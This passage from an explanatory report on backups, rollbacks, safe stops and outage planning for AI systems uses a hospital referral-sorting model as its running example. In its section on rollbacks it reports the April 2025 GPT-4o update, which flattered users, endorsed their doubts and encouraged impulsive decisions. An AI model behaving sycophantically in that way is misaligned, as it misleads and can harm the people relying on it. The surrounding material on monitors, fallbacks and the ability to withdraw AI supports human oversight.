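where a is the number of earlier retries and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The wait roughly doubles each time, from one or two seconds to a maximum of 30. They call this remedy sufficient, but delays don't create capacity. A backup limited to 15 requests a minute needs at least six minutes to serve 100, while the first five waits add up to little more than half a minute. Pandey and Singh used a different backup for their final results.

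A circuit breaker limits the damage by stopping calls to a failing service. After five failures in a row, for example, the hospital's software might send all letters to the backup for a minute. It then tries one letter on the main model and resumes normal traffic only if that succeeds. The hospital can also reserve part of the backup's capacity for its most urgent clinics, so that a backlog of routine letters doesn't use it all.

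Regular drills show whether failure detection and the switch to the backup work. A backup can break while idle, for instance when its password expires, and nobody will notice until the next switch. If this happens once a year on average and every drill reveals it, the backup is unusable about 4 per cent of the time with monthly drills and about 37 per cent with yearly drills. More frequent drills therefore raise coverage. The hospital can also send the backup a few real letters every day, but only a full drill shows whether it can handle Monday morning's workload.

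### Going back to an earlier version

An earlier version of a model can serve as a backup in case an update is faulty. Melliar-Smith suggested the same arrangement for recovery blocks, with a new release as the primary version and an older, thoroughly tested one as the backup. Engineers can roll back to the old version without first finding the fault. For example, Anthropic withdrew one of its August changes from Claude Sonnet 4 even though its engineers could not reproduce the suspected bug on that model.

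OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of a larger rollback. On Thursday 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

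OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to switch back. Results had looked good in tests before the release and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and released the model anyway. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look favourable.

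The hospital can roll back only if its provider still offers the old version. It should ask for a version that won't change, where possible, and test each new version against the old one on the same letters before switching. Rolling back doesn't correct the update's mistakes. If the new version placed every arthritis letter one level too low for four days, those patients will still be in the wrong queue. The hospital needs a record of which version sorted each letter to find them.

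## Safe stops, simpler backup systems and people as the fallback

When an AI model fails, another model or an earlier version of the same one can take over. Some systems don't need an AI backup because they can simply stop, and others can hand the work to a much simpler program or to a person. Which option is good enough depends on what would happen if the work stopped immediately.

A chatbot that tells patients about visiting hours can be fail-safe, meaning that it stops in a harmless state when it fails, because patients can telephone reception instead. A ventilator that breathes for a patient has no harmless way to stop, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working despite the fault. A car on a motorway can stop, but something has to steer and brake until it does.

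In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid distinguishes systems that can switch off from those that must keep running until they reach a "minimum risk state". The table applies this distinction to several cases, including McDermid's own examples of trading, cars and ships.

| System | If it stops now | What it needs after a failure |
|---|---|---|
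| Hospital chatbot | Patients telephone instead | Nothing |
| Share trading | Traders wait | An automatic halt when prices leave a set range |
| Referral sorting | Letters pile up, harmlessly at first | A doctor or another program within hours |
| Car in traffic | It may crash or block the road | Tens of seconds of control, to reach the roadside |
| Ship at sea | It drifts | Days of sailing to port, or holding its position until help comes |
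| Ventilator | The patient stops breathing | Uninterrupted operation |

A system that has to keep going can often run in a degraded mode, with reduced service. A ventilator that normally adapts each breath to the patient could fall back on a fixed rhythm. The hospital's rule program could pick out the obviously urgent letters and leave the rest for later. Because a degraded mode only has to prevent harm, its program can be far simpler than the AI.

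### A simple controller behind a capable one

The Simplex architecture uses this difference. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set it out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

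Sha returned to the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) and began with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program work on the list only through a small verified program, which allows it to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. This closes the gap in Melliar-Smith's acceptance test, which a list with altered numbers could pass. The system then only has to check that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

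Commands to a machine are harder to check, because nobody may be able to tell whether a particular turn of the wheel is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one, but if it might not, the simple controller takes over.

Simplex has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

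Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller can do only one thing, which is to brake in a straight line at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The monitor measures the free road ahead ten times a second, and the car covers 2 metres between measurements. The brakes take 0.4 seconds to grip, during which the car covers another 8 metres. The monitor must therefore switch once the free road is 50 metres or less. If it measures 51 metres, the AI stays in control until the next measurement, at 49 metres. The monitor then switches, the brakes grip with 41 metres left, and the car stops a metre short of the lorry.

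The monitor works without information about the AI's plan. If the AI was about to change lanes, the car braked unnecessarily. The guarantee comes with some unnecessary switches to the backup, which later versions of Simplex are designed to reduce. One method replaces the fixed threshold with a calculation of where the car could be in the next few moments. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this method for controllers that use machine learning, provided that the calculation finishes in time.

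The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, which doubles the braking distance to 80 metres. If the monitor still waited until the lorry was 50 metres away to brake, the car would hit it at about 50 km/h.

The monitor also has to detect the lorry. If it gets its measurements from the AI's own vision software, it will miss any object that the AI misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is part of a line of work that extends the architecture to perception by having a simpler, different method also check for obstacles.

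According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the capable controller can't corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them, and that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly under all the faults the design allows for. They don't have to verify the capable controller itself, which is the main advantage of Simplex for AI, since nobody can yet verify a large learned model. The backup also doesn't have to match the AI's abilities.

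Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Boeing had decided against having separate teams write the aircraft's flight software, but it gave the 777 two sets of control laws. The normal set was new and complex. The secondary set came from the Boeing 747, where it had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the new laws, the aircraft was supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the old laws could handle.

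### Defining danger

Simplex needs a definition of danger that a program can check. Braking has one because speed, distance and road surface determine whether the car can stop. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few external measurements are often enough even for a complicated system. They compare operators, who can protect a nuclear reactor by watching its flows, temperatures and pressures, to a vet, who can follow an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and pulse.

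A referral letter has no such measurements. To check whether "within a year" is dangerous for the patient with the aching jaw, the monitor would have to recognize giant cell arteritis from the letter, which the model failed to do. A rule about sudden loss of vision covers one danger. The hospital could write a hundred more rules, but they would still cover only the dangers and wordings that somebody had foreseen.

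Even for machines, each system needs its own switching rule, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says of two systems that use deep learning. Some work by AI agents allows such a rule. *GURU* (2026) describes a design for engineering and operations in which learned agents propose answers, validated programs such as equation solvers serve as backups, and a rules engine selects which to use. A rule can check whether a calculated orbit is consistent with the laws of motion, but deciding whether a letter describes a frightening headache takes judgement.

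A deployer may be able to define part of a danger even when nobody can define all of it. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients dose themselves with morphine after surgery. No engineer can verify the patient, but the pump can limit the dose. The hospital could do something similar if family doctors mark their letters as urgent or routine. If the model chose a less urgent level than the family doctor had marked, the booking software would use the doctor's level instead, so the model could never make a patient wait longer than the doctor intended. However, the letter about the aching jaw would still go into the twelve-month queue if the family doctor had marked it as routine, and the hospital could no longer move overcautious referrals down.

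### When a whole fleet stops

Driverless taxis show how a safe stop can go wrong. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. In some cases, though, the software sends a remote employee a request to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer.

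Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports at least 63 retrievals and over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The second figure seems to be a count of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

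Outside evidence supports Waymo's explanation, although the company had an interest in playing the problem down. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Emergency services also found Waymo's staff overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to the transport authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

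Waymo's cars had separate brakes, cameras and computers, but they all relied on the same remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty if cars need help at different times. But if 800 cars requested help at once and each request took an assistant one minute, all 70 assistants working on nothing else would need more than 11 minutes to answer them.

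Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has no power, so that they ask less often. This reduces the staff's workload by leaving more decisions to the cars, which is sensible if the cars judge dark junctions well. The cars have crossed 7,000 such junctions, which is good evidence that they usually do.

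Stopping in a traffic lane perhaps should not count as a safe stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard definitions of driving automation should set a minimum standard for a "minimal risk condition". If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it one level of automation lower, among cars that depend on a person to take over. Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Software that treats each car separately may not find the order in which they have to move.

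In a more sudden stoppage in China, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) writes that they stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that nobody was hurt. But Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

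The police suspected a system failure. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought that a fault in the software or in the connection to Baidu's central computers had triggered each car's safe stop. The investigation was still open, so this explanation was plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, each car stopped as its designers intended, but they had not planned for a hundred cars stopping at once.

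Traffic can flow around one stopped car, but a hundred stopped cars can close a city's main roads to ambulances. Operators therefore need to consider what happens if the function stops for all of their cars as well as for one. A design that copes with one stopped car may need to let cars move to the roadside without outside help to cope with a failure across the fleet.

### People as the backup

McDermid writes that people can override a system only if they have the time, the knowledge and the skill to do so.

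People have much more time to take over in some deployments than in others. A car at 72 km/h covers 100 metres in the five seconds that a remote assistant might need to understand a scene, so the assistant can't be relied on to stop it in an emergency. Waymo's assistants therefore don't drive. They answer questions, and the car's software may reject their advice. A specialist who takes over the hospital's letters has hours, so a person is a much better backup there.

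People acting as the fallback need a source of knowledge other than the AI. McDermid warns that people whose only information comes from the system may end up clicking "OK" whatever it proposes. If the model's summary leaves out the aching jaw, a specialist can still catch it by reading the letter itself.

The fallback also needs enough people. Suppose the hospital receives 300 letters a day and a doctor needs three minutes to read each one. While the model works, it holds back 30 doubtful letters a day for doctors, who need an hour and a half to read them. When the model stops, the same doctors have 15 hours of reading a day. If they can spare only five hours, they read 100 letters and the backlog grows by 200 a day. For a day or two, the hospital could use the rule program to choose which letters they read first. In a longer outage, it would have to call in more doctors.

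Outsiders can't make this calculation for robotaxis. Seven companies answered Senator Ed Markey's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Whether doctors lose their skill

Skills fade without practice, and people lose that practice when an AI does the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

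The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced such an AI. They compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the 1,443 examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

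The result could have other explanations. The study was not randomized, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas. The time of year or a general trend could also have contributed, because the study covered only two short periods in a single country.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

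| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors had found more polyps with it, but after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors kept almost none of this gain without the AI, so they had learned little from it.

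The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial has the better design because it followed doctors in a planned sequence, but six experienced doctors are too few to rule out a real loss. A commentary on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, has a more hopeful title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The evidence so far doesn't establish that experienced doctors perform worse without AI after using it for a few months, and it doesn't cover the effects after ten years or on doctors who have always worked with AI.

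The hospital can protect itself with little extra work by having each specialist sort 20 letters a week without seeing the model's answer. This keeps the specialists in practice and gives the hospital a steady supply of letters with known answers, which it needs anyway to test the model.

### Being able to withdraw an AI

A backup also matters when the AI still works but its operator no longer trusts it. Suppose the hospital suspects that its model treats some group of patients unfairly. It can switch the model off in a minute, but if nobody else can sort the letters, doing so is sure to cause harm the same day, while the harm from the model is uncertain and spread over months. Managers will be tempted to leave the model on and wait for more evidence. If the specialists can take over the next day, the hospital can switch the model off on suspicion alone and turn it back on if the suspicion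 proves wrong.

The argument's one empirical premise is that people put off withdrawing an AI when they have no good replacement. A test came in March 2026, when US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their military use. He allowed six months for the phase-out. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), some staff deliberately delayed the phase-out, while others went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel. Palantir, a defence contractor, had to rebuild parts of a targeting system. One supplier's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the phase-out.

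Other models were available, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that while swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. A replacement therefore makes withdrawal practical only if it has already passed its tests and staff know how to use it.

The Pentagon case isn't a perfect test, because the staff didn't think the model was misbehaving. They considered it better than the alternatives, and some expected the dispute to end before the deadline. Staff who believed a model was dangerous might give it up faster. But early suspicions of misbehaviour are seldom conclusive, and that is when a manager most needs an easy way to withdraw the model.

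A provider can also withdraw a model without notice. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American government order barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. A customer that had already tested one of the other models could switch to it that evening. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's advice to British companies after the event, gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent signs up all new clients. The practice might tolerate a few days without the agent, but weeks could be disastrous. The law firm recommends preparing and testing a way to carry on with another provider, older technology or manual work.

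A serious objection is that a hospital with a backup may feel safe enough to take more risks with the AI. It might shorten the tests, let the model sort cancer referrals as well, or stop checking its answers. The backup would then cause some of the failures it was supposed to guard against.

How much this matters depends on how many failures the backup catches. With the earlier example's coverage of about 0.6, four failures in ten still get through, so the hospital could give the model 2.5 times as much work (1/0.4) before as many failures reached patients as without a backup. With a coverage of 0.2, the limit would be only 1.25 times as much work. Both figures assume that the new letters are no harder or more dangerous than the old ones. Cancer referrals would be more dangerous, so the benefit would disappear sooner.

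The objection justifies going without a backup only if deployers are more careful when they lack one. The Pentagon made Claude part of its daily work, including operations during the conflict with Iran, even though it had no certified replacement ready. Organizations adopt AI because of commercial pressure and convenience, whether or not they can replace it. Going without a backup would then leave the risk in place and make it harder to undo.

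The hospital can deal with the objection by making two separate decisions. It should use the model's record of mistakes to decide which letters the model may sort, as if no backup existed. Before it extends the model to a new clinic, it should switch the model off there for an ordinary working day and see whether the specialists can keep up.

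## Outages of hosted models and the infrastructure rivals share

How often the hospital's specialists have to take over depends partly on how often the model's provider goes down. Over the 90 days to late April 2026, Anthropic's Claude was available to customers' software about 99.05 per cent of the time, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). That means roughly 20 hours of disruption, or about 83 hours a year at the same rate, close to the 88 hours assumed in the earlier calculations.

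Outages also seem to be getting more common. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), Americans reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with one of four AI services on six days in the first quarter of 2025 and on 51 days in the first quarter of 2026. Part of the rise may reflect user growth, since a bigger service gets more complaints during an equally serious outage.

### What a request depends on

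Before a hosted model can process a referral letter, the hospital's software has to send the letter over the internet to the provider's network, where a sign-in service checks the hospital's account. A router then picks a region, which is a group of neighbouring data centres, and a scheduler finds chips there that have the model loaded. The chips need electricity and cooling.

If any stage fails, the hospital gets no answer. Suppose there are six stages (network, sign-in, routing, scheduling, chips and power), each working 99.9 per cent of the time and failing independently. The service then works 99.4 per cent of the time (0.999⁶), which leaves about 52 hours of downtime a year. A perfect backup for the chips alone would only reduce this to about 44 hours.

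A failure domain is everything that a single event can take down. A power cut may take down one data centre, while a sign-in fault can affect every region and every model. OpenAI describes a configuration update that stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, causing errors in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API (the connection through which customers' software uses the models).

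Routing faults can also spread widely, and they can make spare machines useless. According to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), an incorrect rule sent requests to the wrong machines in June 2025, and most requests to one part of the API failed for 13 minutes. OpenAI reports that on another occasion, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, overloading those machines for about 40 minutes.

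Faults closer to the chips have tended to hit particular models. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued tasks at once, which left several models short of capacity for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). Later that month, a slow network between Anthropic's own machines caused errors in two Claude models. The incident stayed open for nearly ten hours, until engineers had moved the work to healthy machines (Anthropic, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6*, 2026).

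A fault at a supplier can also disrupt a provider's service. On 23 July 2026, a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure began routine network maintenance, and its software extended the work to devices it should have left alone. This cut off traffic to and from one region at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) writes that its engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and that service first recovered after three and a half hours. Then the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious requests switched on in other regions and dropped legitimate traffic. Service fully recovered at 2:26 p.m.

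The July outage began in one region, but the supplier's defences spread it to others. A customer with a backup in a second region might have lost both. OpenAI has since promised to run more services in several regions, automate more of the switching between them and rehearse the loss of a region.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had overlapping outages. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The table gives the outage times (Pacific), which WIRED collected from the companies' notices and statements.

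| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6:23 a.m. (first notice) | 6:30 a.m. (first notice) | 7:43 a.m. |
| End | 9:16 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. (fix in place) |
| Company's explanation | An infrastructure problem | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee | A routing error |

On these figures, all three services had problems at the same time for 34 minutes, but the true overlap may have been longer. OpenAI's incident record, preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), runs from 7:58 to 9:55, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second period of errors after the first fix. If ChatGPT's errors continued until Claude recovered, the overlap was about an hour and a half.

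Some Claude models seem to have kept working. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's record, lists errors in seven Claude models, all from the larger Mythos, Fable and Opus lines. Notebookcheck reported during the outage that Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, seemed to be working. But WIRED says Claude Sonnet 5 had similar trouble briefly after 9 a.m. WIRED also says xAI reported outages across all its platforms and services. However, the only xAI API services Xinhua lists as affected are those for the eastern and western United States, so Europe's may have kept working.

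Google's Gemini probably kept working as well. Some users complained about it that morning, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Google had not acknowledged an incident and that its service history showed none.

### Shared cause or coincidence

Nobody has established a common cause for the three outages, but Anthropic does have a known connection to Memphis. In May 2026 it announced that it would use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) places Colossus 1 in Memphis. SpaceX is xAI's parent company. After the September outage, xAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

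The Memphis outage may therefore have taken some of the machines that run Claude offline. But the statement didn't name the partners or the building, and Anthropic did not attribute its infrastructure problem to an outside supplier. A sudden loss of chips could explain why the larger Claude models failed and Haiku didn't, but so could a software fault on the machines that serve the larger models. Anthropic posted its first notice seven minutes before xAI did, but this doesn't show whose machines failed first, because staff may report a problem well after it starts.

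The evidence for a link to OpenAI is weaker. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions a social media theory that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT in large numbers. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge. WIRED found that Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure had reported no outages that day, which is evidence against another possible cause, a failure at a large internet company that serves all three.

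Chance is a more plausible explanation for the simultaneous outages than it may seem. If each of the three services were down 1 per cent of the time, in separate two-hour outages that began at random, all three would be down together about once in 76 years. But outages are more likely in working hours, when engineers make most of their changes and demand is highest. If every outage fell in the busiest quarter of the week, each service would be down 4 per cent of that time, and all three would be down together about once in five years. If a problem in Memphis did bring down both Grok and Claude, only the timing of OpenAI's routing error would have to be a coincidence.

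### Damaged buildings and urgent patches

Physical damage can put a data centre out of action for much longer than a routing error can. Improve the News' *Claude AI suffers major outage amid popularity surge* reports that objects struck an AWS data centre in the Middle East in early March 2026 and started a fire that forced a complete power shutdown. It also attributes an outage of Claude to the damage, but that link is unverified. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records about an hour of errors on 2 March but gives no cause.

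A backup in another building may not help if it is only a few kilometres away and the same storm or attack could reach it. A more distant backup protects against both, but its answers are slightly slower and it sometimes creates legal problems. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' letters to another country.

Shared pressure can cause failures at organizations that share no machines. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

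The Associated Press reported that many organizations are racing to patch security flaws that AI has been finding in widely used software. This patching can itself cause failures, and the US director of national intelligence blamed it for the outage at the National Security Agency.

Installing an urgent patch on a system and its backup on different days keeps a faulty patch from disabling both, but leaves the one patched later open to attack in the meantime.

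### Another region, another provider or a local model

The hospital can protect itself against outages by renting the same model in a second region, renting a model from a second provider, or running an open-weight model on its own machines. The table compares the three.

| What fails | Second region | Second provider | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Helps | Helps, unless both providers use it | Helps |
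| The main provider's sign-in or routing | Usually no help | Helps | Helps |
| The hospital's internet connection | No help | No help | Helps |
| Access to the model, for legal or commercial reasons | Usually no help | Often helps | Often helps |

A second region is the easiest backup to add because the model and the prompt stay the same. The hospital needs to find out whether its provider lets customers choose the region. If the provider chooses, the hospital has to wait for the provider's engineers to move its traffic. In July, OpenAI took about an hour to begin moving traffic.

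A second provider covers more kinds of failure, but the hospital has to test a model that behaves differently and write a separate prompt for it. How much protection it gains depends on which two models it pairs. If the hospital had used Claude Opus 5 as its main model on 3 September with Grok as the backup, it could have been without a model for two and three quarter hours. With ChatGPT as the backup, the gap would have lasted between half an hour and an hour and a half, and with Gemini there would probably have been none. Referral letters can wait through even the longest of these gaps, unless they come from an emergency department.

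The hospital could have foreseen one of these risks, because Anthropic had announced its Memphis contract four months earlier. That contract was a good reason not to choose Grok as the backup for Claude. Gemini might also share data centres with Claude, because Anthropic rents capacity from Google, as well as from Amazon and Microsoft. Every data centre that two providers share raises the common-cause factor β for a customer who pairs them. The hospital should ask both providers which companies' data centres will process its letters, and ask again every year, since these contracts change quickly.

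Anthropic uses several suppliers and three kinds of chip, so the loss of one site need not stop Claude if the remaining sites have enough spare capacity to take over its work. A supplier's failure can also expose weaknesses in a provider's own systems. In October 2025, an error at a supplier revealed an unexpected fault in Anthropic's infrastructure that slowed the recovery, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*.

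A smaller model from the same provider is a cheap partial backup. If the hospital had tested Haiku on its letters beforehand, it could probably have kept sorting them that morning without a second contract. Such a backup would not help if Anthropic's sign-in service failed.

The best models the hospital could run locally are now close to the hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

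Running a model of this class takes expensive hardware. The weights of a trillion-weight model, stored at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes of memory, which requires seven 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. In practice the hospital would buy a server with eight such GPUs, for several hundred thousand dollars, and leave it idle most of the year. It could instead rent GPUs from a cloud company only when it needs them, but it would then depend on a data centre again and might find none available during a large outage.

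The hospital probably doesn't need the strongest model to sort letters. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one good graphics card. Even at a minute per letter, it would sort the hospital's 300 letters in five hours. In the rare-disease test described at the start, an open-weight model chose the right department as often as GPT-5.1. The hospital would still have to test a smaller model on its own letters, because the weakest models in such tests do much worse than the best.

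Local machines fail too, and a hospital has fewer engineers to repair them than Anthropic or Google have. But a local backup model only has to work while the hosted one is down. A fire in the hospital's server room would stop the local model but not the hosted one, so a single event is unlikely to stop both unless it also stops the booking system.

### Losing access without a breakdown

The hospital can lose access to a hosted model that is working normally. Providers retire old versions, usually with some months' notice, and a retired version becomes unavailable in every region on the same day. A provider may also suspend the hospital's account over an unpaid bill or a suspected breach of its rules. The two sides may fail to agree on a new price, or a government may intervene.

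The American order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. This differed from an outage because a second copy of Fable 5 in another region would have stopped at the same moment as the first, and only a different model could have taken over. The Pentagon's ban covered all of Anthropic's models, so Pentagon staff and contractors needed another provider. A future order could cover every provider in a country. If that country were the United States, a hospital abroad with two American models would lose both.

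Nobody can remotely switch off a model the hospital has downloaded, but a government can still forbid its use. This may matter for Kimi if the hospital's country restricts Chinese AI, and could be a reason to choose an American model despite its longer lag.

A customer who loses access to a model also can't tell how long the loss will last. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were running again by 3 September, when they appeared in Anthropic's list of models with errors, so that loss lasted less than twelve weeks, but a retired model never comes back. Doctors who can read 100 of the 300 letters that arrive each day would face a backlog of 6,000 after a month, so they can cover for the model during an outage but not after the hospital loses its contract. The hospital would then need a second model good enough to become the main one. It would also need its own copies of the prompts, the sorted test letters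 and the record of past decisions, because anything stored only in the provider's account may become unreachable.

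## How risk analysis decides whether a backup is needed

The hospital can't afford every backup described so far, and some of them would protect its patients very little. Risk analysis is a way to compare them. It has five steps:

1. Name the harm to prevent.
2. Estimate how often it would happen and how bad it would be.
3. Find what can cause it.
4. Decide how much of it is tolerable.
5. Choose the cheapest measure that reaches that level.

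Engineers then repeat the steps, because a new measure can cause new harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system that protects an aircraft's electronics but might itself fail. They trace accidents in modern aircraft to safety requirements that didn't cover every hazard, and write that none happened because the makers failed to check the finished system against its requirements.

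The wording of the harm affects the rest of the analysis. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises against mentioning a part or a cause at this stage. If the hospital wrote "the model goes down", it would look only for the causes of outages. The wording "an urgent patient waits longer than the specialists would want" also covers misread and unopened letters.

### From the parts to the harm

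Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of the system's parts. For each part, the engineers write down how it could fail and what would happen next. Part of the hospital's list might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect on an urgent patient | How the hospital notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No answer | Waits until the service returns or a doctor reads the letter | A time limit expires |
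| Model | Level too low | May wait a year | Perhaps only when the patient falls seriously ill |
| Booking software | Loses the letter | Gets no appointment | The patient telephones |
| Doctor | Skims a letter that the software held back | May wait a year | Perhaps never |

Many teams score each failure from one to ten for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. An outage might get 4 × 5 × 1 = 20, and a level that is too low might get 9 × 6 × 9 = 486. The combined score can mislead, because a rare, obvious failure that kills a patient could get 10 × 2 × 1 = 20, the same as the outage. The hospital should therefore also consider severity separately.

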